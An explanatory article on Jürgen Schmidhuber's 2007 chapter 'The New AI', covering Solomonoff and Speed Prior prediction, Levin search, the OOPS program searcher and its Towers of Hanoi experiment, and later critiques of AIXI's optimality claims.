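# Jürgen Schmidhuber's chapter "The New AI" (2007): universal learners, program search and predictions about physics

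## What is the chapter, and what did it mean by a "new AI"?

"The New AI: General & Sound & Relevant for Physics" is a survey chapter by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. He reviews mathematical results, many of them then only a few years old, about the best possible way to predict data, search for solutions and choose actions. He claims that researchers can build AI on these results instead of on methods that merely happen to work. Physicists also predict new observations from old ones, so he thinks the same mathematics has consequences for physics, and he offers several predictions about the universe.

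### How the text came about

The chapter belongs to a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two developers of AI software. Pei Wang, who wrote another of its chapters, dates the start of the compilation to 2001 in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction to the field that he still updates. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In his reference list of 2003, Schmidhuber still cited the book as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, forthcoming from Plenum Press.

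The editors accepted the chapter in 2002. IDSIA issued it as technical report IDSIA-04-03 in February 2003, and Schmidhuber revised it that November. Springer published the book at the end of November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. The chapter is on pages 175 to 198, according to the contents list in dblp's *Artificial General Intelligence 2007* (2007). The next chapter is Schmidhuber's on the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. After that comes Marcus Hutter's chapter on AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. Hutter did this work at IDSIA, funded by a grant of Schmidhuber's, so more than a hundred consecutive pages of the book came from one research programme.

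In December 2002 the two men had also run a workshop at NIPS, a machine learning conference. Its announcement, *Universal Learning Algorithms and Optimal Search* (2002), opens with a sentence about a "renaissance" in universal learning that reappears nearly unchanged in the chapter's conclusion. The announcement attributes to "the optimists" the view that the future will belong to universal or near-universal learners, and adds in one line that the pessimists disagree. In the chapter, Schmidhuber makes the optimists' claim in his own voice and does not mention the pessimists.

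Three years after the book, Schmidhuber (2010) published the survey again as *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*. This version kept much of the wording and added a history of AI since 1931, a theory of creativity and a new ending. The title no longer mentioned physics, but the text kept the predictions about the universe.

### The ideas that the argument needs

Schmidhuber treats everything an observer has seen so far as one string of bits, x. A program is also a string of bits, and a universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. A string is computable if some program prints it, and a probability distribution is computable if some program calculates its values. For example, a long record of fair coin tosses usually follows no rule, but the probability of each outcome, one half, is easy to compute.

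To predict is to ask which continuation y is most likely to follow x. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(xy | x) = P(x | xy) P(xy) / P(x)

Here xy is the string x followed by y. P(x | xy) equals 1, because any string that begins with xy also begins with x. P(x) is the same for every candidate y, so the ranking of the candidates depends only on P(xy), the prior probability that the observer gave to the whole string before seeing any data. Suppose the observer has seen 01, and the prior gives 0.2 to strings that begin 010 and 0.05 to strings that begin 011. Then P(01) is 0.25, and the next bit is 0 with probability 0.2/0.25, or 80 per cent.

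The remaining difficulty is explaining why the prior probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05 rather than the reverse. Schmidhuber appeals to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations to complicated ones, and looks for an exact measure of simplicity. One such measure is program length. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program about as long as the results themselves. The Solomonoff prior, from the 1960s, is based on program length. Schmidhuber's own Speed Prior also depends on how long the computation runs.

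### How a guarantee can hide a huge constant

Many of the results in the survey concern asymptotic optimality. Computer scientists usually compare methods by how their running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. A method is asymptotically optimal if, on large problems, it takes at most some fixed multiple of the fastest method's time, however large that multiple is.

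Suppose an unknown 100-bit program solves a problem in n steps. A search can find a solution by running all programs side by side and giving each a share of the time equal to its prior probability. If the unknown program's prior probability is 2^-100, the search needs roughly 2^100 × n steps, where 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. Because this factor does not depend on n, the search counts as asymptotically optimal. On a computer that carries out ten trillion steps a second, the unknown program would solve a problem of size 1,000 in a ten-billionth of a second. The search would take about four trillion years, roughly 300 times the age of the universe. A clumsy method that needs n² steps would take a ten-millionth of a second, and the search is faster than this method only when n exceeds 2^100.

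In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a technical paper behind the chapter, Schmidhuber acknowledges that constant factors can matter, noting that the last runner in an Olympic 100 metres final may be only a constant factor slower than the winner. He also quotes Leonid Levin, who invented this kind of search in 1973: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Hutter later found a method that shrinks the constant factor to barely more than 1 for every well-defined problem, but it adds a fixed cost for searching through proofs, which may be just as enormous. An added constant is better than a multiplied one because it matters less as problems grow, but either can make a method useless. Schmidhuber says that one may regard both searches as academic exercises. He wanted a kind of optimality that accounts for the constants, and his candidate was OOPS, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which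 stores the programs it finds and reuses them on later tasks.

### The case for a new AI

Schmidhuber starts his argument by criticizing most AI systems of the previous fifty years as very limited, based on heuristics (rules of thumb that often work but come with no guarantee), or both. He is referring to, among other things, the long line of work that followed the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that was much less general than its name suggests.

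A theory of optimal prediction had existed since Ray Solomonoff's papers of the 1960s. It could serve as a basis for AI, because a machine that predicts optimally should also be able to act well by computing the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward and carrying it out.

Schmidhuber gives two reasons why AI researchers neglected the theory for decades. Most of them ignored theoretical computer science in general, and they associated this part of it with excessive computation. The second reason was fair, since the theory's most general theorems concern methods that no computer can carry out. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of the name "artificial intelligence", recalls that many theorists, for their part, held AI in contempt for its lack of hard results, and that Niklaus Wirth, the creator of the programming language Pascal, linked it to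 astrology.

Around 2000, according to Schmidhuber, researchers (many of them at IDSIA) found computable and even feasible variants of the optimal methods, so computing demands were no longer a reason to ignore such methods.

Schmidhuber asks whether a field with roots in the 1960s deserves the word "new". He answers that it does, because recent work on "practically feasible computable variants of the old incomputable methods" revived the field. The 2010 version traces the roots back to the 1930s, to Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof and Konrad Zuse's first computers, which makes the word harder to defend.

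That answer depends heavily on the word "feasible". Hutter's error bounds for Solomonoff's predictor were recent, but nobody could run that predictor, so the bounds alone could not answer the complaint about how much computation such methods need. In the anniversary essay Schmidhuber concedes that the universal methods do not yet lead directly to practical general problem solvers, because their initial overhead may be large. He considers recurrent neural networks, which feed their own earlier states back into the computation, the most promising in practice, especially long short-term memory, a design that he and Sepp Hochreiter had published in 1997. No theorem of the kind emphasized in the chapter covers those networks. Of the methods in the survey, OOPS is the strongest evidence that the new AI was new in the sense he meant, since he had run it on a personal computer.

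### What "general" and "sound" amount to

The methods are "general" in that they assume little. Traditional work on learning from reward often assumes that the best next action depends only on the current input, and traditional statistical learning theory often assumes that observations are independent of one another. Schmidhuber drops both assumptions and requires only that the environment's responses come from some computable probability distribution. He argues that if this were false, nobody could formally specify the environment, let alone write sensible scientific papers about it.

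This is still an assumption, though a weak one. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, their introduction to the book, Pennachin and Goertzel point out that results like Hutter's apply to the physical world only if ordinary computation can reproduce what happens there. They believe it can, but note that the physicist Roger Penrose does not. The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready raise a different doubt. According to these theorems, all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Schmidhuber and Hutter put the theorems on the agenda of their workshop, and the NIPS announcement describes them as dealing with the special case of data drawn from a uniform distribution. This reply is reasonable, because if all strings are equally likely, the past holds no information about the next bit. Universal learners assume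 that the world is more regular than that.

People give the "G" in AGI more than one meaning. Wang distinguishes systems that can solve whatever humans can solve from systems that can solve all computable problems. Many people now equate AGI with large language models under the first meaning, while AIXI counts as AGI roughly because of the second. He notes that the second meaning is exact but that critics find it unrealistic. Schmidhuber's meaning is closer to the second than to the first.

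"Sound" means that the guarantees are theorems. They are relative guarantees, in that an optimal predictor will not do much worse than someone who knows the true probabilities. It will still be wrong about a fair coin half the time. The guarantees don't cover how long a particular problem will take on a particular machine.

The two adjectives also apply most fully to different methods. The predictors that need the weakest assumption cannot be computed. The Speed Prior does allow computable predictions, but Schmidhuber has to assume that a program generates the data themselves, including apparent coin tosses, and he calls this stronger and more radical than Solomonoff's assumption. OOPS runs on real hardware, but its guarantee is for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

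Schmidhuber's bluntest statement of why proofs should matter so much is in the anniversary essay. He describes two convincing ways to do AI research. One is to build something that solves an interesting unsolved problem by any method, such as beating the best human Go player, where "success will outshine any lack of theory". The other is to prove that an algorithm is optimal for an important class of problems. He argues that next year's heuristics may replace this year's, while theorems are "for eternity". The 2010 version of the chapter ends with this passage instead of the forecasts for 2015 and 2040.

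The comparison is a little lopsided. A proof stays true, but people keep using a technique because they have the computing power to run it. His example of lasting value, the old optimal methods of probability theory, consists of techniques that need little enough computation for everyday use. In Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. It combined neural networks with tree search and had no proof of optimality.

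### How the editors placed it

Pennachin and Goertzel sort AI projects into eight families, including symbolic, neural and evolutionary ones. They put Schmidhuber's work under "program search", which they describe as newer. Researchers in this family start with a formal theory of intelligence, define impractical algorithms that provably achieve it, and then look for approximations that are more practical but "less universally able".

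The editors valued the theory because Hutter's results show that an ideal solution exists if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour. In their view, the remaining problem of building AGI is then essentially a matter of time and memory. They recognised that this problem is large, since a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time must in effect try every other program before it finds the best one. They attributed the huge constants to that overhead.

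The editors saw OOPS as a serious attempt to bridge the gap, and singled out its results on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. They wrote that getting from abstract information theory to even a limited working system was "no small achievement", but that scaling up from toy examples to human-level intelligence remained "a huge task" for OOPS and its rivals. The choice of puzzle supports their caution, because by their own account the General Problem Solver had already solved the Towers of Hanoi without any learning. The interest of Schmidhuber's result therefore lay in how OOPS found a solution. The editors were not neutral judges, since they had a competing system, Novamente, and gave it an excellent chance of success, though they also wrote that the book's approaches were so contradictory that a good percentage of its contributors had to be significantly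 wrong.

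## How can a predictor be optimal, and what does the Speed Prior change?

Bayes' rule turns a prior into predictions, so everything depends on the prior. Solomonoff's idea was to let a computer run random programs. Suppose a universal Turing machine takes its program from fair coin tosses, one bit at a time. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(-l(p))

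The sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. Each program includes only the bits that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. Coin tosses produce a particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand attempts and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion, so short programs get the most weight.

### Why Solomonoff's prior predicts well

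Suppose the data come from some computable distribution μ, which the observer doesn't know. Someone who did know it could write a decoder, a program that reads random bits and turns them into samples from μ. If the decoder is k bits long, the coin tosses spell it out with probability 2^(-k). From then on, the machine prints data starting with x with probability μ(x). Therefore

M(x) ≥ 2^(-k) μ(x)

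for every string x. M may give the data less probability than μ does, but never less than a fixed fraction, however much data arrives. Mathematicians say that M dominates μ.

A forecaster's log loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The inequality implies that M's total log loss is at most k ln 2 nats more than that of a forecaster who knows μ. Since this limit covers the whole infinite future, M's predictions must approach the true probabilities.

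Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, extended the argument to any way of scoring predictions in which each one costs between 0 and 1. Let L be the total loss that the informed predictor should expect, and D the expected extra log loss of the uninformed one. The uninformed predictor's extra loss is then at most

2D + 2√(LD)

If the data follow a fixed rule, the informed predictor's loss L is zero, and M makes only finitely many errors. If the data are partly random, both predictors keep incurring losses, but the gap between their losses grows only like the square root of L. Hutter also showed that no predictor can have a substantially better bound in general.

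Schmidhuber illustrates this with 1,000 commercial packages for forecasting the stock market. If one adds up their probabilities, suitably weighted, and a single package is close to the truth, "you still should get rich". With equal weights, this mixture gives every price history at least a thousandth of the probability that any one package gives it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the best package's by at most ln 1000, about 6.9 nats, however long the forecasting runs. If the best package's probabilities are the true ones and its loss on some other score is 10,000 points, the mixture's loss is at most about 540 points higher, or 5 per cent. At a million points, the excess is at most about 5,300, or half a per cent.

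The mixture does nearly as well as the best package, but it won't make money if no bet is profitable even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Hutter's theorem about games of chance therefore includes the condition that a profitable bet exists.

M extends the mixture from 1,000 packages to all programs, which makes it impossible to compute. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing x may still print it later. Running the programs for longer can only raise the running total, which approaches M(x), but there is no general way to tell how far it still has to go, so M is computable only in the limit.

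Schmidhuber first went further in this direction in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), where he considered machines that may revise what they have printed, as long as each bit eventually settles. He compared them using Gregory Chaitin's number Omega, the probability that a program made of coin tosses ever halts. An ordinary machine, which cannot change its output once printed, needs a program of about n bits to print the first n bits of Omega. A machine that may revise its output upwards, treating it as a number that can only grow, needs only about log n bits. Schmidhuber proved that some strings have equally short descriptions on machines that may revise freely, but no short description on machines that may only revise upwards. In the chapter, he calls such objects "Super Omegas". He also constructed a prior that dominates M and is still computable in the limit, and the loss bounds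 carry over to it. These wider priors require weaker assumptions about the world than M does, but they are no more usable, and he concedes that the extra patterns they cover might be impossible to detect.

### From a postulate to the Speed Prior

The Speed Prior, which Schmidhuber also published separately as *The Speed Prior* (2002), rests on his stronger assumption that a program generates the data themselves. He adds that computing time is scarce for the machine running this program, and so postulates that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most proportional to 1/t.

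The postulate limits a total and leaves the probability of each single string open. For a definite prior, Schmidhuber uses GUESS, a procedure that runs a random program on a random budget of time. In its original form it works like this:

1. Toss a coin until it comes up heads. If that took i tosses, the budget is 2^i steps.
2. Run the machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the budget.
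3. Stop when the number of steps exceeds the budget.

The Speed Prior S(x) is the probability that the output of GUESS starts with x. Consider a program of l bits that needs T steps to print x. The coin has to spell out the program, which happens with probability 2^(-l). Reading the program halves the budget l times, so the budget must start at about 2^l × T steps, and the chance of one that large is about 2^(-l)/T. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the program's contribution to S(x), up to a constant factor:

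2^(-2l) / T

A program's length l counts twice because a longer program is harder to guess and uses up more of the budget. A program that needs more than t steps contributes less than 2^(-2l)/t. The terms 2^(-2l) add up to at most 1, because no complete program on this machine is the beginning of another. Together, such programs therefore contribute at most 1/t, as the postulate requires.

Suppose one program of 10 bits prints the data in 2^40 steps, about a trillion, and another of 20 bits prints it in 2^10 steps, about a thousand. M gives them weights of 2^(-10) and 2^(-20), so the first counts 2^10 times as much as the second. S gives them weights of 2^(-60) and 2^(-50), so the second counts 2^10 times as much as the first. If the two programs disagree about the next bit, and no other program matters, M and S predict opposite bits, each with probability close to 1.

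S is computable because large budgets are unlikely. A budget above 2^k steps has probability 2^(-k), so one can try all the smaller budgets, stop, and bound the remaining error. M has no stopping point that gives such a bound.

Schmidhuber also proved that if some program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, then programs whose running time grows faster than f contribute a share of S that shrinks to zero as n grows.

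Schmidhuber then claims that the Speed Prior, S, gives near-optimal predictions. If the process behind the data runs on a different computer, or is not the fastest possible, the data come from some other distribution S′. He argues that S dominates S′, so Hutter's loss bounds apply. This is correct for the distributions that S does dominate, but Hutter remarked in 2003 that it was unclear which those were. Roughly, Schmidhuber had shown that S predicts well when the data come from a distribution that already resembles S.

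He also had some experimental support for GUESS. In earlier work, a very similar search found weights for small neural networks from a few training examples, and on several toy problems these networks generalized far better than conventionally trained ones. However, the experiments tested a search that favors short and fast programs, not how well S predicts sequences.

### How well does S predict, and at what cost?

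*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) supplied the missing analysis. Its results concern polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n.

If a program generates the data deterministically in polynomial time, the number of errors S makes grows at most logarithmically with the length of the data. (The proof is in the version posted online; the abstract in the conference proceedings leaves S's predictive properties open.) Whenever S predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the probability S assigns to the data so far. But S(x) can't fall much below 2^(-2l)/T, so S can make at most about 2l + log₂ T errors. For a 100-bit program that needs n² steps to print n bits, that is about 240 errors over the first million bits and about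 260 over the first billion.

Filan and colleagues showed that an algorithm can approximate S(x) to any chosen relative accuracy in time exponential in the length of x, but that no algorithm can do so in polynomial time. They proved the second part by constructing an adversarial sequence. If a polynomial-time method existed, one could use it to build a sequence in which each next bit is the one to which the method gives the lower probability. Building this sequence would take polynomial time, so S would soon predict it almost perfectly. The method's predictions would be wrong at every step, so it couldn't be a close approximation of S.

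The same argument shows why M is incomputable. A predictor that learns every sequence in some class can't belong to that class, because someone could then use it to build a sequence in the class that it fails to learn. Any predictor as general as M must therefore also be incomputable.

Approximating S takes less computation when the data are simple. If some program computes a sequence in polynomial time, approximating S along that sequence also takes polynomial time. But the bound in the proof contains a factor of 2^(2l), where l is the program's length in bits. For the 100-bit program this factor is about 10^60, which is again the kind of huge constant that asymptotic optimality ignores.

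For random data, Filan and colleagues could not prove a useful bound for S because of the double penalty on length. A typical string of n coin tosses has no program much shorter than n bits. Its true probability is 2^(-n), but the proof guarantees it a probability of only about 2^(-2n) under S. The possible extra log loss therefore grows in proportion to n, which makes the bound useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that the good bound really does fail for S.

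They therefore proposed a variant in which a program contributes 2^(-l)/T, so that length counts once. It also satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, so the postulate alone doesn't single out S. In the example of the two programs, the variant favours the faster one by a factor of 2^20. If a program can estimate the true distribution to within a constant factor in polynomial time, the variant's extra loss over n predictions is at most of the order of √(n log n). An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk achieves something similar and runs in polynomial time, but the user has to fix the time limit in advance, and the method fails on sources that need longer.

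The variant takes much longer to approximate than S. It needs doubly exponential time in general, and exponential time even on the simple sequences where S needs only polynomial time. This is because there are about 2^l programs of length l, each with weight 2^(-l), so very long programs still matter as a group. Only the time it takes to read them reduces their contribution.

Schmidhuber could answer that, on his assumption, random data don't exist. The logarithmic bound would then cover all data, provided that the program generating them is fast. But a user who doubts the assumption has no guarantee for S on noisy data. The university record for Filan and colleagues' paper lists six citations, so the question seems to have attracted little further work.

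### Does the choice of machine matter?

All of these priors depend on program length, which depends on the machine. A string that requires a thousand-bit program on one machine may need only one bit on another that has the string built in.

For prediction, the standard reply is the invariance theorem. If a translator of c bits lets one machine run another's programs, the lengths of their shortest programs differ by at most c bits, and the bound on M's errors rises by at most about c. For the Speed Prior, the corresponding reply is Schmidhuber's argument about S′, in which the translator's length counts twice. The argument works only if translation slows programs by at most a constant factor.

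The reply is sound in the long run, but c can be arbitrarily large. If it is a million, the theorem guarantees nothing about the first million bits. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, called identifying "natural" Turing machines the field's most important and probably hardest open problem. Markus Müller had tried to solve it by weighting machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist.

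The problem is more serious for an agent that acts. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose the action, it considers every program that would have produced its history so far, weights each by 2^(-l), where l is the program's length, works out which plan has the highest expected total reward, and takes that plan's first step. Schmidhuber's version, AIS, uses the Speed Prior, S, for the weights, so that a computer can at least approximate the predictions. Their convergence to the truth again depends on S dominating the true distribution.

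Schmidhuber reports two optimality theorems for AIXI. The first is that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The second is that its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of a class, if some policy can achieve this for the whole class.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that neither theorem establishes much about the class that matters here, all computable environments. No policy meets the second theorem's condition for that class. The first theorem is uninformative because every policy is Pareto-optimal there, including one that never does anything. If a policy A were not Pareto-optimal, some policy B would do at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The two would have to act differently after some history. But the class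 includes an environment that reproduces this history, then gives full reward forever if the agent makes A's choice and none if it doesn't. B does worse than A in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

They also showed how a bad choice of machine can ruin AIXI. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is a machine whose prior gives about 99 per cent of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once it deviates. As long as the agent does nothing, its observations fit this environment as well as they fit the ordinary mixture, so the weight stays at about 99 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from acting, so it will do nothing if it expects more than that from doing nothing.

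This machine need not be exotic by the usual measure, since it can run the ordinary machine's programs with about seven extra bits. The change would cause a predictor to make at most about seven more errors. The predictor can recover because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter, who invented AIXI, conclude that no non-trivial optimality result for AIXI remains that is independent of the choice of machine, although AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. Their construction works for Bayesian agents in general, so AIS is not obviously exempt. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops even AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

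Defenders can reply that such machines are unnatural, but they would then have to say which machines are natural, and that problem is unsolved. Requiring a short translator to and from some reference machine doesn't solve it, because the choice of reference machine would also need a justification.

A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter cite Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum on any machine. It achieves this by trying actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap where no good options remain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the problem similarly and recommends exploration such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were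 true.

Hutter had mentioned another reply in 2009, that AIXI is optimal by construction because it maximises expected reward under its own prior. He called this the "easy way out". An agent that does nothing because of a bad prior is also optimal in this sense.

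## How does OOPS search for programs, and what did it solve?

The predictors and agents in the last section weigh every program at once. Program search is easier, because it requires only one program that works and a quick way to check that it does.

### Levin search and its constant

Levin search starts from a probability P(q) for every program q, such as 2^(-l) for a program of l bits. It then works in rounds:

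1. Set a time limit T of one step.
2. Run and test every program q for at most P(q) × T steps.
3. If no program has solved the problem, double T and repeat step 2.

Take a program with probability 1/1,000 that needs 5,000 steps. It gets enough time once T reaches 5 million, which happens in the round where T is about 8.4 million. All the earlier rounds together cost about as much as this last one, so the whole search takes under 17 million steps. In general, if a program p solves a problem of size k in f(k) steps, the search takes at most a small multiple of

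f(k) / P(p)

Asymptotic optimality does not account for the constant factor 1/P(p), which may be huge. Hutter's search replaces this factor with a fixed overhead. It looks for proofs that programs are correct and fast, and runs the program with the best proven time limit.

The method is practical when there are few options. Schmidhuber gives the example of a designer who doesn't know whether a planning program should search depth-first or breadth-first. Running both side by side, with half the time each, takes at most twice as long as running only the better one.

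His own standard, bias-optimality, takes such constants into account, so it gives a limit on search time that asymptotic optimality does not. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for any total time T, it solves every problem that has a solution p, with probability P(p), needing at most P(p) × T/n steps, including the time for testing. It is called bias-optimal if n is 1. If a solution has a probability of one in a million and takes one second to run and test, a bias-optimal searcher finds a solution within a million seconds, or about 12 days, and an 8-bias-optimal one within about three months.

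Levin search is close to bias-optimal on a single problem, but it starts every new problem with the same program probabilities. Schmidhuber and his colleagues earlier tried raising the probability of each successful program by a fixed learning rate. This worked on some tasks that traditional reinforcement learning could not solve, but a change that suits one problem can slow the search on the next. OOPS instead makes earlier solutions available for reuse in new programs, without changing the old probabilities.

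### How OOPS works

The user supplies a set of instructions, called tokens, with their initial probabilities, and a series of tasks in a fixed order. OOPS runs each program as it builds it, adding a token whenever execution passes the last one. If an unfinished program, or prefix, makes an error such as dividing by zero, OOPS discards it and every program that begins with it.

The probability of a program prefix is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A prefix can change the probabilities of the tokens that follow it, so the start of a program can change how OOPS searches for the rest. Schmidhuber therefore sees no fundamental difference between learning to solve a task and learning to search better.

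Once a program solves the current task, OOPS freezes it in read-only memory. Later programs can call the frozen code, or copy it, edit the copy and run the result.

For each new task, OOPS uses half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one. It tests these only on the new task, because the successful program is frozen and completes the earlier tasks without requesting another token, so code added after it cannot affect them. The other half goes to programs that start from scratch, which must solve every task so far if the user wants one general solver.

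Levin search assumes unlimited memory, but OOPS needs little because it explores one branch of possible programs at a time and records the old contents of each memory cell that a program changes. When a program prefix has used up its share of the time, OOPS restores those contents and tries a different token. This backtracking takes about as long as running the prefix did.

If a program p solves the task in k steps, OOPS finds a solution within about 8k/P(p) steps. Splitting the time, doubling the time limit and undoing changes each contribute a factor of 2. Schmidhuber expected a total factor of less than 100 on ordinary computers, including hardware overheads.

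The probability P(p) in this bound depends on the frozen programs. If a short program can solve the new task by calling an old solution, its probability may be much higher than that of a program written from scratch. However, useful code becomes harder to find as more programs accumulate, because computing its address takes a longer program.

### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on a 1.5 GHz personal computer, using a small language inspired by Forth, in which instructions pass values to one another on a stack. The language had 73 initial instructions, five of them specific to the tasks.

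The first 30 of the 60 tasks concerned strings of n 1's followed by n 2's, such as 111222, and the n-th task was to produce every such string up to length 2n. The other 30 concerned the Towers of Hanoi, with up to 30 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n - 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks. A short recursive procedure produces all these moves by moving the top n - 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, and then the n - 1 disks on top of it.

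OOPS solved the first string task in less than a second and the first five within about an hour, mostly by adding tokens to a clumsy program. After about 0.3 days it found a new five-token program, `defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp`, which works for every n. It then solved the remaining 24 string tasks in about 20 milliseconds.

The puzzle with one disk took less than a millisecond more. A program for up to two disks came after more than a day, and one for up to three disks after about three days:

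`c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp`

This program solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Running it on the remaining 27 tasks brought the total time to about four days, during which OOPS tested about 94 billion prefixes.

The program uses the earlier solution through its first three tokens. `c3` puts the number 3 on the stack, `dec` reduces it to 2, and `boostq` raises the probability of every instruction in the second frozen program, which is the general solver for strings. Those instructions include `defnp`, `calltp` and `endnp`, which begin, call and end a recursive procedure. The last seven tokens use them to build the solution to the puzzle.

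Schmidhuber had already boosted six other instructions by hand, which left `defnp`, `calltp` and `endnp` with a probability of 1/511 each. After `boostq`, each has a probability of about 1/12, and the program needs them four times in all (`calltp` twice). The increase more than makes up for the three extra tokens, whose combined probability is 0.003. The seven-token procedure alone had a probability of 4.5 × 10^-14, compared with 9.3 × 10^-11 for the full ten-token program, which is about 2,000 times as high. Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at "a factor of 1000 or so" and estimates that the search would otherwise have taken several years.

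### How much of the solution was built in?

Without the string tasks, OOPS failed to solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week. The experiment therefore shows that OOPS can speed up a search by reusing the solution to an apparently unrelated problem. But Schmidhuber had also supplied much of what the search needed:

- a symbol for each peg, and the number of disks;
- instructions for moving a disk and for exchanging the roles of two pegs;
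- higher probabilities for the numbers that refer to these instructions, and for `boostq`, `dec` and `by2`, which doubles a number.

He acknowledges that this was substantial prior knowledge. The recursion instructions, which he defines in an appendix, were at least as important. `defnp` begins a procedure that stops when n is 0 and otherwise reduces n by one, and `calltp` makes the procedure call itself with a fresh copy of its inputs. Four of the seven tokens in the puzzle's solution are recursion instructions. OOPS had to find where to put the calls, the disk move and the exchanges of pegs, but the form of the recursion was built in.

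The speed-up also depended on the initial probabilities that Schmidhuber had boosted by hand. If all 73 instructions had been equally likely at the start, the same arithmetic would give the seven-token procedure a probability of about 9 × 10^-14 and the ten-token program only about 2.5 × 10^-17. Reusing the string solver this way would then have slowed the search. Reuse helped because he had made `boostq` likely in advance, to express his belief that instructions that were useful once may be useful again.

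Schmidhuber compares OOPS with earlier learning systems, which had managed three to five disks, and with planning programs, which tended to fail above 15 disks. The planners searched through sequences of moves, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly as disks are added. OOPS instead searched for a program whose length does not depend on the number of disks. The comparison is a good argument for searching among programs when a short one exists, but it is weaker evidence of how OOPS would do on problems without a neat recursive solution.

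Schmidhuber admits several other limits. Given one hard task, OOPS does not invent a series of easier ones and freeze their solutions, so a teacher has to choose the series, and a badly chosen series may take longer to solve than the hard task alone. OOPS also has to reset its surroundings after each failed attempt. This is easy in a simulation, but a real robot arm may knock something over, and if OOPS can't undo the change, it loses its theoretical guarantee.

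### Optimal relative to what?

Bias-optimality takes the initial probabilities as given, so it cannot make up for bad ones. Schmidhuber calculates that if he had used hindsight to keep only the instructions in the seven-token procedure, the procedure's probability would have been 1.2 × 10^-6, about 13,000 times that of the program OOPS found with the help of its earlier learning. With those instructions, OOPS could have solved the puzzle for ten disks in less than an hour, without training on easier tasks first.

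Even much faster computers would let OOPS search for only slightly longer programs. Schmidhuber expected computers to become a billion times faster over 30 years, and called this "quite promising" for systems like OOPS. Each extra bit of program doubles the search time, and a billion is about 2^30, so that speedup allows about 30 more bits. Choosing among 73 equally likely instructions takes about 6.2 bits, so 30 bits is roughly five instructions.

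Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running as fast as physics allows, might find an additional 200-bit program within a minute, even if the program itself ran for 10^20 steps. In the experiment's language, that is about 32 tokens. He expected additional programs of 300 bits, about 48 tokens, to remain out of reach for centuries. Longer programs are feasible only if earlier solutions or the user's knowledge make most of their tokens easy to guess.

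### From search to acting

OOPS needs to know at once whether a candidate program has succeeded, but an agent's choices may pay off only much later. Schmidhuber illustrates the difference with an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box holds 100n Swiss francs and the right one 2^n. The left box is better for the first nine trials, so a good searcher would settle on it. In the tenth, the left box holds 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024. A good reinforcement learner, a system that learns from rewards, should work out the pattern and switch before it sees the right box overtake the left.

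Schmidhuber proposes combining two copies of OOPS in an agent. In each cycle, the first copy spends a fixed time searching for a better program to predict observations and rewards. The second then searches for a program whose actions lead to the highest predicted reward, and the agent carries out that program's next action. He reports no experiment with this design and concedes that it isn't necessarily the best use of limited time, even though OOPS is near-bias-optimal on suitable series of tasks.

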